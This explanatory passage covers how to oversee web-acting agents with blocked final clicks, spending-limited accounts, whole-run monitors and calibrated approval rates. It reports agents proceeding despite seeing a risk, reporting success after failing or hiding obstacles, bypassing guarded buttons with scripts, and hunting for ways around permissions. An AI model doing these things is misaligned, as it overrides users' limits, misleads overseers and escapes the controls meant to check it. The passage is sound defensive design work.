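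The harness should block the final click until the approver confirms it. Instructing the agent to ask first is not enough, because agents in Shayegani and colleagues' study often saw a risk and went ahead. The approver needs to see the values currently in the form, such as "14 to 16 March, one room, $310, non-refundable". The agent's summary is a poor basis for approval because agents sometimes report success after failing or leave out an obstacle they met.

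A settings page may save each change as the agent makes it, with no final button for the harness to guard, and an agent that runs scripts may bypass the button where there is one. In either case, the harness can block the request that would change the data, as ClawBench did with final orders, or the office can have the agent work on a copy and let a person transfer the result.

Approving actions one at a time can also fail because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. After its incidents, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity.

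Restricted permissions limit the damage when approval fails. A booking agent can have its own account, a payment card with a $400 limit and no access to the company's other bookings. An agent that files expense claims needs permission to create claims but not to delete them or approve payments. Neither agent needs the right to change its own permissions, its monitoring or the approval step. Unlike an instruction, a spending limit still applies if the agent misreads the page, clicks a deceptive pop-up or goes too far in trying to finish the task.

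Tight permissions can also block legitimate work, and a persistent agent may look for a way around them. It helps to give the agent an easy way to ask for access and to end a task as unfinished.

Too many approvals can be as bad as too few. The 1,000 forms in the earlier example lose $4,000 a month to errors. If each approval takes a clerk 30 seconds at $30 an hour, one approval per form costs $250 a month. If the clerk catches 80% of the errors, the company avoids $3,200 in losses. If the harness instead asks for approval at each of 12 clicks per form, the clerk must answer 12,000 requests a month, which takes 100 hours and costs $3,000. A clerk who has clicked "approve" thousands of times may stop reading the requests. If the share of errors caught then falls to 30%, the company avoids only $1,200 in losses, $1,800 less than the approvals cost.

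The catch rates are guesses, but an office can measure its own by adding a few forms with planted errors to the queue before the commit and counting how many the clerk stops. It can also relax the rule as evidence builds up. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. If a careful clerk checks 300 forms of one kind and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The office could then check only a sample of the low-value forms of that kind until the model or harness changes.
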